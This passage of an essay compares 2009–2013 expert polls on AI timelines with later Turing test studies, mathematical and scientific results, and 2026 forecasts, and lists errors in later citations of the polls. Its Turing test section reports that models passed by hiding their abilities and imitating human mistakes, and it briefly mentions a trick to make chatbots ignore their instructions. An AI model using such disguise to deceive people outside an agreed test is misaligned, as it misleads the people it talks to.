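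Such a test is weaker here because the three AGI-09 milestones are not independent. Progress in language models could bring several of them closer at once, so reaching all three would count for less than three separate successes. The test is also valid only if what arrived is what the respondents had in mind.

### The Turing test

In Turing's design, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and then decides which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported results from five-minute tests of this kind in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a 15-minute test.

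For the five-minute tests, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. A typical game had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes. A model passed if interrogators did not identify the human significantly more often than they would have by guessing.

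Under this rule, careless interrogators who guess at random would let any machine pass, so Jones and Bergen included the 1960s program ELIZA as a check. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| System | Told to play a persona? | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
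| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, the researchers gave the model only some background, such as recent news, and told it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the real person in almost three quarters of games. In the 15-minute version, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5.

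Some AGI-09 respondents correctly predicted that a machine would need to hide its superior abilities to pass the Turing test. One of the most reliable reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts was that a witness did not know something any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes like a person. The respondents also thought this disguise would be hard to build and hardly worth paying for, but written instructions were enough. Bergen adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

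The best interrogators said something strange, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried a common trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, but few people did either. Most made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

#### Stricter and longer tests

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, doubt that the five-minute experiment was demanding enough. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in almost a quarter of games, and nobody paid them extra for being right or checked that they had understood the rules. Participants also switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, which may have confused them. In their own test, Rahimov and colleagues gave each person a single role and used a short quiz to screen out inattentive participants. If the tester chose correctly,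 both the tester and the human responder had their 50-cent fee doubled, so the two humans were working together against the machine. They report that an off-the-shelf model that can pass a simple two-minute test fails theirs, which lasts only five minutes.

They also cite two results for older models. In a test with no time limit, interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97% of cases. In another, with sessions of about seven minutes on WhatsApp, they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten cases. The extra time could explain why these results differ from Jones and Bergen's, but so could a different model, prompt or group of judges, so the results don't show that current models fail longer tests.

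Rahimov and colleagues also object to any experiment in which a machine scores above 50%. A perfect imitation of a person should win half the time, so a higher score suggests to them that the experiment is flawed. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people behave. Real people fit that idea to different degrees, and a machine can fit it better than most of them. This answers the objection well, but it also means that a score of 73% measures something other than being indistinguishable from a person.

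*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports the longest recent test, a Finnish study of 36 games played in Finnish in May 2026. Each game lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected GPT-5.2 to fail, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They described the experiment to the model and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona themselves. This partly addresses Bergen's doubt.

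Seventeen of the final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong, and three judges were undecided. The model met the researchers' preregistered standard for passing. Judges who relied on style did worst. They took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, but the model produced both.

However, the Finnish games took a long time but included few questions. Each judge asked about five, fewer than an interrogator would get through in Jones and Bergen's 15 minutes, and had to answer someone else's questions while waiting. The sample is also small. With 17 correct verdicts out of 33, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%, so judges like these might be right two times in three.

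None of these tests matches the one-hour version that the organisers told some AGI-09 respondents to assume. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, to future work. Nobody seems to have run the test pictured by the AGI-09 respondent who wanted judges trained in psychiatry and AI.

Forecasters seem to agree that a machine had yet to pass the harder version of the test when these results first appeared. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass by 2029. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine has to fool at least two of the judges. Barnett (2020) posted a question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, on Metaculus, a website that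 collects forecasts from the public. In October 2025, seven months after the first report from San Diego, the 525 forecasters gave a machine an 85% chance of passing. On a related question about a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges, the median date was May 2029.

A machine passed a five-minute test in 2025. A respondent with the AGI-09 medians would have given about a 20% chance of a pass by then. The result favours the nine respondents who expected a pass within ten to twenty years over those who expected one in the 2050s or later, as long as they meant a short social conversation. The forecasts of any who meant a demanding hour-long test cannot be judged yet.

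### Third-grade schoolwork

AI Impacts describe this milestone as passing an online third-grade test. By that definition, the respondents were too cautious. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI reported that its program Aristo had answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam, which is for students about five years older than third-graders. Aristo could do little else, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, solved 92% of a standard set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, wrote essays and scored well on exams for university applicants. It could probably have passed any written test for eight-year-olds.

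If 2023 is the year of arrival, the relevant probability is lower than the 34% in the table. A straight line between the medians gives

10% + 40% × 3/10 = 22%

because only three of the ten years from 2020 to 2030 had passed. A forecaster should get credit for the chance she gave the event by the time it happened, and waiting until 2026 to look makes her seem better than she was.

The form, though, referred to solving problems as well as a third-grader, and children that age solve many problems that are not on any exam. They can find a lost shoe, learn a playground game by watching it once, settle a quarrel with a sibling, and help set the table in an unfamiliar house. They also learned to speak from a tiny fraction of the words needed to train a language model.

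Robotics has improved, and several companies have shown robots folding clothes. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers thought laundry folding was more likely than not to be feasible within ten years. No robot on the market can be trusted to cope alone in an unfamiliar kitchen as a sensible eight-year-old would. The AGI-09 respondent who expected a machine to pass the exam without a child's intelligence described the AI of 2023 fairly well. Later models reason much better but still lack most of a child's practical abilities.

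The accuracy of the forecasts depends on whether respondents were thinking of an exam or a child. For an exam, early dates were right, and dates of 2030 or later were too late. Forecasts for a child may still turn out to be right, or even too optimistic.

### Nobel-quality science

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding that shape in a laboratory could take months or years.

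The evidence for the quality of DeepMind's AlphaFold is unusually good. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give competitors the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so competitors cannot look up the answers. Assessors independent of the competitors then compare the predictions with the measurements. In late 2020, AlphaFold's predictions for most of the proteins were about as accurate as the measurements.

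Whether AlphaFold reaches the AGI-09 milestone of Nobel-quality science depends on whether the program or its developers did the science. The academy honoured the people, who chose the problem, designed the network and trained it on some 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over half a century. The physicists who built the electron microscope and the scanning tunnelling microscope also won a Nobel Prize, in 1986, but people did not credit the science to the instruments. AlphaFold does more than a microscope, because it predicts the structure itself instead of producing an image for a person to interpret. But it cannot decide that protein folding is worth studying, notice an odd result or propose an experiment.

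The AGI-09 respondents would probably not have counted AlphaFold, because it is a very clear example of a system built for one task. A looser reading would make their estimates look strikingly good, because AlphaFold's decisive result came in 2020, the median date they gave for a 10% chance. It would also favour the seven respondents who expected Nobel-quality science by the 2020s, according to the chart by Goertzel and colleagues.

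General-purpose models are closer to what the respondents meant, and by 2026 their makers were claiming original results. Such claims are easiest to check in mathematics, although it has no Nobel Prize. In January 2026, people used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing program from the company Harmonic, to obtain a proof of problem 728 on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Lean, software that checks each logical step, accepted the proof, so readers do not have to trust the AI or its maker on whether it is valid. People still had to decide what Erdős meant, because his original wording allowed trivial answers, and not many mathematicians had spent years on the problem.

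AI companies announced more ambitious mathematical results later in 2026. For these too, it matters whether the proof is written in a form Lean can check or only in ordinary mathematical prose, where an error can go unnoticed until specialists have read it closely. A correct proof can still be unimportant, and mathematicians need time to judge its importance because they have to see what others can do with the result.

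Claims in biology are harder to check, because someone has to do the experiments and because it is often unclear what the machine contributed. In February 2025, Google reported that its AI co-scientist had taken two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it, so their experiments provided an independent test, which supported the suggestion. *New Scientist* then pointed out that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group that contained an important part of the idea. The system's contribution was still useful, but smaller than the first reports implied. Judging the biology claims of 2026 requires knowing what the scientists had already found and how much of it they gave the model.

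A Nobel Prize would not settle the matter soon, since many laureates wait decades and even AlphaFold, which was honoured quickly, waited four years. If a general-purpose model did Nobel-quality work in 2026, the work might not be widely recognised as such until the 2040s, about when the median respondent expected the milestone. On the evidence so far, AI has made a Nobel-worthy contribution as a scientific tool, but it is still disputed whether it has made one as a scientist. It is therefore too early to credit or fault the AGI-09 respondents for their 20% figure.

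### What the 2011 respondents thought would put HLMI within five years

The 2011 form included a question whose answers can be checked early. Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents whether they could think of a milestone that, once reached, would make them expect human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within five years. They print 24 replies, two of which amount to "no". Another said the milestone had already been passed, since otherwise nobody would have funded a conference on the subject. That person should have expected HLMI by January 2016, and is the only respondent in the poll whose view of the timing has clearly proved wrong.

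**Brains and animals.** Ten of the 22 positive replies involved emulating a brain or matching an animal. The animals included mice, rats, dogs, crows, monkeys and apes. Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells, and in 2025 another team mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A mouse brain has around 70 million nerve cells, and an emulation would have to reproduce what the cells do as well as how they are connected. It is less clear whether AI has reached the intelligence of a rat. Language models are far better than rats at everything that involves words, but no robot moves through a cluttered space as well as a rat does.

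One respondent named winning an Oxford Union-style debate as a milestone. IBM came close to testing this in February 2019, when its Project Debater argued aloud for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. The audience voted before and after, and Natarajan won. Six years later, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported on short written debates among 900 people, some of whom unknowingly faced GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that were not a tie. The milestone has arguably been met in writing, though GPT-4's opponents were ordinary people, and a student audience rewards wit and timing as well as argument.

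**The best mathematicians.** Another respondent would have been convinced by AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators graded Google's solutions, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The Olympiad is for school pupils, who get four and a half hours for three problems whose solutions the setters already know. Great mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that others use for generations. The results of 2026 make AI a serious rival at proving theorems, but they are not yet good evidence that it matches the best mathematicians at this other work. Still, the answer is changing faster for this milestone than for any other on the list.

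**A human-level AI researcher.** Developers use AI to write much of their code and to run experiments under human direction. None claims to have a system that can do a researcher's whole job, from choosing the question to judging the value of the answer. This is probably the most sensible reply on the list, because such a system could speed up the rest of the work. But it is one of the least useful as an early warning, because the system would already be most of the way to HLMI.

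**Useful new algorithms.** One reply listed as a milestone artificial computer scientists that develop "novel algorithms of high utility". In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply certain small matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which anyone can check. It also found a scheduling rule that, by Google's own figures, recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. People still wrote the scoring rules, but this milestone too has arguably been met.

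Two respondents named the Turing test, one adding that the machine should also show logical, creative and critical thinking. If the five-minute result of March 2025 counts as a pass, the respondent who added no condition should expect HLMI by March 2030.

Other replies describe developments that are far from being realized. One reply combined toddler-level intelligence with large quantum computers and ordinary computers that deliver an exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) for a dollar. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s cost about $30,000 and delivered roughly a thousandth of an exaflop, so the price of computing would have to fall by a factor of about 30 million.

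Debating in writing, improving an algorithm and chatting for five minutes are the milestones that have most plausibly been met, and all three are narrow. In 2011 it was reasonable to think that each required general intelligence, because no one had seen a machine do one without the rest. Either the respondents who chose these milestones will be proved right by about 2030, or the milestones were poor signs of HLMI. The respondents who named animals may have made the opposite mistake. They assumed that AI would match the abilities of mice and monkeys before ours, but it learned to write essays first.

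### Surveys and forecasts of 2023–2026

Several recent forecasts have 50% dates close to those of the conference polls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The table compares these forecasts with the older polls and AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

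| Forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | A machine can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | A machine can do most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
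| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

LEAP has the strictest definition of AGI in the table for office work. A system must be for sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panel forecasts when most of its members will agree that such a system exists, which could be years after it first does.

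The LEAP date also answers a narrower question than the others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100, and 2050 is the median only on the assumption that it does. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so for someone who held all these medians, a straight line puts the overall 50% date in the late 2050s. A reader who takes "2050" from both the 2011 poll and LEAP has taken two different quantities.

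The AI Impacts figure of 2047 needs a correction in the other direction because it blends the survey's two question formats. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents who named years, as in the conference polls, put the 50% date 17 years ahead (about 2040), and those who named probabilities put it 34 years ahead (about 2057). The conference polls should be compared with the 2040 date, although the AI Impacts survey asked about machines doing "every task better and more cheaply", a much higher bar than passing the Turing test or doing most professions at a typical level. On a like-for-like question, AI researchers in 2023 were more optimistic about timing than the conference-goers had been.

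Other forecasters expect more progress, and sooner. On Metaculus in October 2025, about 2,700 people gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question's rules require a machine to outscore at least two of three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, when examiners put two hours of questions to them all. The machine does not have to be able to do anyone's job. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in California, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This system can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, AI research then speeds up so much that superintelligence follows within the year, though its lead author thought somewhat later dates more likely.

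A person could hold nearly all these views at once, expecting machines to outscore graduate students by 2028, write any program by 2030, do most office jobs at a typical level by 2040 and outdo the best tenth of professionals in every occupation by 2055. Two people can also give the same year but disagree about how fast AI will progress, if the one who expects slower progress has an easier event in mind. This is probably true of the AGI-09 respondents and the researchers of 2023. Both groups give 2040, but the 2023 group expects a far more capable machine by then.

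All of these definitions measure machines against people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge centre for research on human-inspired AI, describes an article in *Science* that objects to asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. The history of the milestones partly supports this objection, because AI has developed so unevenly that it is far ahead of people in some comparisons and behind an eight-year-old in others.

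Even for a single definition, a date that stays the same does not mean that opinion has stayed the same. Someone who held the 2011 medians and learned nothing in the following years except that HLMI had not arrived should have moved her dates back. She gave it about a 9% chance by October 2026, and once that has come to nothing, her chance of HLMI by 2050 falls from 50% to

(0.50 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.45

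or 45%, and her 50% date moves to about 2056. Anyone who still says 2050 in 2026 has therefore become slightly more optimistic, presumably because of what AI has done in the meantime.

Recent progress suggests that the LEAP experts may be too cautious, at least about the near future. The institute asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed, METR, which runs the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. AI improves fastest at software tasks with clear goals, so beating this forecast would be much weaker evidence about when a machine will outdo nine out of ten lawyers, nursing managers and diplomats at desk work.

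## How and why the polls are still cited

Writers still cite the conference polls, although larger surveys and more careful forecasts have since appeared. Not all of these writers repeat the organisers' warnings.

### The 19% in Bostrom's footnote

Bostrom, who had helped collect the 19% median for human extinction before 2100, brought it to academic readers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argued there that reducing existential risk, which includes permanent ruin as well as extinction, matters more than almost anything else. He wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue", though they relied heavily on subjective judgement.

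A footnote supports this with two figures. One is the 19%, from what Bostrom calls an informal poll of "mainly academic experts" whose views may not represent the wider expert community. The other is the Stern Review's assumption of a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, which over a century comes to

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%. The two figures lie close to the ends of Bostrom's range, but both are for extinction alone. Anyone who accepts 19% for extinction should give a higher number for existential risk as a whole. The Stern figure was also an assumption, made to work out how much weight to give to future benefits, and not the result of a study of extinction. The poll is better support for what Bostrom wrote, because a conference on global catastrophe is a sensible place to learn what people who have examined the issue think. It is much weaker support for the view that the risk really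 is that high.

Bostrom kept the 2008 report's word "informal" and its warning about representativeness, but he did not mention its cautions about blank answers and likely biases. He also called the respondents academic experts, which he and Sandberg had not done in the 2008 report. As the conference's organiser, he may well have known who they were.

His argument hardly depends on the 19%. He takes 10^16 as a cautious number of future human lives on Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then save on average

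10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8

or a hundred million lives. The result is the same whether the total risk is 19% or 2%. A later writer who takes the number out of the footnote and leads with it is giving it more weight than Bostrom did.

HotNews, a Romanian news site, hosts a copy of Bostrom's 2012 preprint, which contains the same footnote word for word, including the cautions. RePEc, a database of economics research, lists papers that cite *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, including one by Seth Baum on asteroids and one by Mollie Gleiberman on effective altruism. But authors can cite the article for its definition of existential risk or its moral argument, so the list doesn't show how often they repeat the 19%.

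Other writers vary in how carefully they use the number. One forum post changes the meaning of the 19% by presenting it as the separate risks "taken together". Beard, Rowe and Fox, in their 2020 review of methods, add a caution about conference polls that is missing from the 2008 report.

### The AI dates in books, lists and web summaries

The dates for human-level AI became widely known through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives the median dates for all four groups and for the combined sample. Müller and Bostrom had told the people they invited to take part in their poll that the answers would be used in a paper and in Bostrom's next book. In the book, Bostrom advised readers to take the dates "with some grains of salt", because the samples were small and not necessarily representative. He also kept a condition that most later accounts leave out, that scientific activity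 continues "without major negative disruption".

Bostrom thought the respondents had given too little probability to a late arrival. A 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. A writer who attributes the poll's dates to Bostrom therefore overstates his confidence in an early arrival.

Two of his changes could mislead readers. He described the poll as "a series of recent surveys", which may suggest four independent studies when there was only one questionnaire. He also changed the questionnaire's "high-level machine intelligence" to "human-level machine intelligence". The definition stayed the same, but the book's wording makes the poll easier to confuse with the stricter 2011 poll, which used "human-level".

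AI Impacts list the polls in their catalogue of 20 surveys, last updated in January 2024. They give each survey's definition and warn that several of the groups surveyed probably contain too many optimists. The catalogue is the most careful secondary account of the AI polls, although it contains several errors.

Accounts of the AGI-09 poll have become narrower over time. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom reported the dates for three of its four milestones, and Müller and Bostrom later repeated the same three. Both accounts omit the dates for superhuman intelligence, the milestone that met the most scepticism, which nine of the 21 respondents thought machines would never reach. The main table in AI Impacts' catalogue includes only the Turing test, as a note below it explains.

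In August 2025 Müller and Bostrom's paper appeared on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. It has the same tables as the 2016 chapter, and its abstract still refers to the probability that the best experts "currently" assign to high-level machine intelligence, although the answers date from 2012 and 2013. A line at the top identifies the paper as a 2016 book chapter, so a careful reader will not mistake it for new research, but someone who copies only the posting date could make the opinions look twelve years more recent than they are.

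Two months later, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cited Bostrom's book for a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI "around 2040-2050". The sentence omits the number of respondents and Bostrom's warning. The paper then claims a trend towards earlier dates, citing recent interviews with Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026–2027) and Yann LeCun, then at Meta (2040–2050 or later), among other examples. LeCun, whom the paper calls the most sceptical, gives about the same dates as the median respondent of 2012–2013. This is only suggestive evidence of a trend, because an AI company's chief executive and a well-known critic are not a new sample of the people Müller and Bostrom asked.

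The surveys in AI Impacts' catalogue do not show a steady trend either. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected human-level AI seven years later than the combined median of 2012–2013, but 14 years earlier than those surveyed in 2016. The comparison with 2012–2013 is a poor measure of changing opinion, because both the questions and the people differed. The 13-year shift to an earlier date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is better evidence, because those two surveys asked nearly the same questions of similar groups.

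*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, makes less use of the old poll. It lists Müller and Bostrom's poll among the major surveys but takes its main findings on timing from the surveys of 2022 and 2023. It warns that the framing of a question can change the answers substantially and that experts have no track record in predicting AGI. These cautions apply to expert surveys in general, and the review does not mention that 170 people replied to Müller and Bostrom.

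### Errors in later accounts

The least reliable of these accounts is a web page on AIMultiple, a technology research site. Dilmegani, in *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* (2025), writes that 550 people answered Müller and Bostrom's question. The organisers sent it to 549 people and received 170 replies. The mistake probably came from their own description of the people they invited as "ca. 550 participants". Because of it, readers cannot tell that 379 people did not answer. It also makes the sample look more than three times as large as it was, which would reduce the sampling error by a factor of about 1.8 if the sample were random.

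Dilmegani also reports that the experts saw a better than 50% chance of AGI emerging *between* 2040 and 2050. But the range of 2040–2050 in the paper's abstract covers the different groups' 50% dates. A person with the combined medians, who gives 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, sees a chance of an arrival between 2040 and 2050 of only about

40% × 10/35 ≈ 11%

if her probability rises in a straight line. Most of her 50% belongs to the years before 2040.

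The figure of "8,590 predictions" in the page's full title adds together 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 participants in Metaculus forecasts, and 12 entrepreneurs and researchers. The Metaculus count is itself a sum of the forecasters on four questions, so anyone who answered all four is counted four times. One of the surveys on the page, with 475 respondents, did not ask for a date. The total does not show how precise any single date is, though a reader may take it for a very large sample.

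| Account | As reported | In the original |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts on the 2011 poll | First quartile of the 10% dates is 2015 | 2020 (2015 is the earliest answer) |
| AI Impacts on the most-cited authors, 2013 | 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 | 2024, 2050 and 2070 |
| AI Impacts on the philosophy and theory group | Response rate of 43% | 49% (43 is the number of replies) |
| Dilmegani on the 2012–2013 poll | 550 people answered | 170 of 549 |
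| Dilmegani on AGI-09 | AGI around 2050 | Median dates from 2030 to 2045, depending on the milestone |
| Müller and Bostrom on Michie's 1972 poll | Percentages that add up to 62 | Probably numbers of people |

The first error in the table makes it look as if a quarter of the 2011 respondents saw a 10% chance of human-level AI within about four years. The correct figure is nine years, and 2015 was the earliest date anyone gave. The second error is the copying mistake that hides the gap between the most-cited authors and the AGI group. The organisers' results on PT-AI, the published chapter and Bostrom's book all have the correct dates.

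The organisers, Müller and Bostrom, made the last error themselves when they read five values off Michie's graph and labelled them as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, which leaves more than a third of the respondents unaccounted for. They make sense as numbers of people, because Grace counted 63 respondents. On that reading, 27% chose twenty years, 31% chose fifty and 40% chose more than fifty, which fits AI Impacts' description of the same poll.

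AI Impacts also contradicts its own table. Its summary puts the medians of two of three polls that asked for dates without probabilities in the 2050s, but the table gives 2030–2050 for Klein's online survey and more than 50 years, or after 2056, for AI@50.

None of these mistakes changes the general picture of opinion in 2009–2013, but some affect how far a reader should trust it. Those about the 550 participants make the poll look bigger than it was, and those about the most-cited authors make its best-known researchers look more optimistic than they were.

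### Why writers still cite them

People may still cite the polls because little else exists from the period. Before 2015, seven of the groups in AI Impacts' catalogue gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Six of these groups come from AGI-09, the 2011 Oxford poll and Müller and Bostrom's poll, and the seventh is a set of interviews with 37 people. On extinction, Bostrom noted in 2013 that scholarly treatments were rare, and in a footnote he gave only the Oxford poll and the Stern assumption. This scarcity explains well why people cited the polls at the time, but not why someone who wants to know what researchers think in 2026 would use them.

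The polls' place in a time series better explains why they are still cited, and the citing works support this directly. AI Impacts arranges the surveys by year and compares earlier medians with later ones. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* uses the old dates as background to newer ones. Müller and Bostrom had this use in mind. They phrased their questions to resemble those in earlier polls, wanted to see how the answers changed over time, and thought it might be worth repeating the questionnaire.

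It is harder to show that the polls are still cited because their results are short and quotable, since hardly anyone explains in print why they chose a number. One clue is how the AGI-11 poll has been treated. It had almost three times as many respondents as AGI-09, but they ticked broad periods, so there is no median year to quote. AI Impacts leaves the poll's result cells blank, and neither Müller and Bostrom's review of earlier polls nor Dilmegani's page mentions it. A usable number seems to have mattered more than sample size. However, the AGI-09 results also appeared in an academic journal, which makes them easier to find and more respectable to cite.

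Prominent authors probably helped too. Goertzel (2015), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, examined the arguments of Bostrom's book at length and called it "celebrated". The 2025 paper cites that book for the poll instead of Müller and Bostrom's report. Dilmegani introduces the poll by describing the two organisers' positions and publications, but not the people who answered. These passages show that the book and its author's reputation brought readers to the poll, but whether the poll would have been forgotten without them is conjecture.

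### What a careful citation includes

A citation should state who answered, how many of those asked did so, and the year in which they answered, which can be long before the year of publication. If it gives a predicted date, it should also give the poll's definition of the machine, the level of probability and any condition, such as the absence of a global catastrophe. When group medians differ as much as they did in 2012–2013, they should appear beside the combined figure. Writers should take all of these details from the original report. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, so the numbers of its two technical reports, 2008-1 and 2011-1, are worth including to help readers find a copy.

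A writer could cite the extinction figure and its limitations in one sentence: "In an informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, participants gave a median 19% chance of human extinction before 2100; the report does not state how many answered, and leaves out blank replies."

Two sentences are enough to cite the best-known AI dates: "In 2012–2013, 170 of the 549 people invited from four groups replied, giving a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming no major disruption to science. The median was 2040 among AGI conference attendees and 2050 among the 29 respondents from the group of most-cited AI authors."
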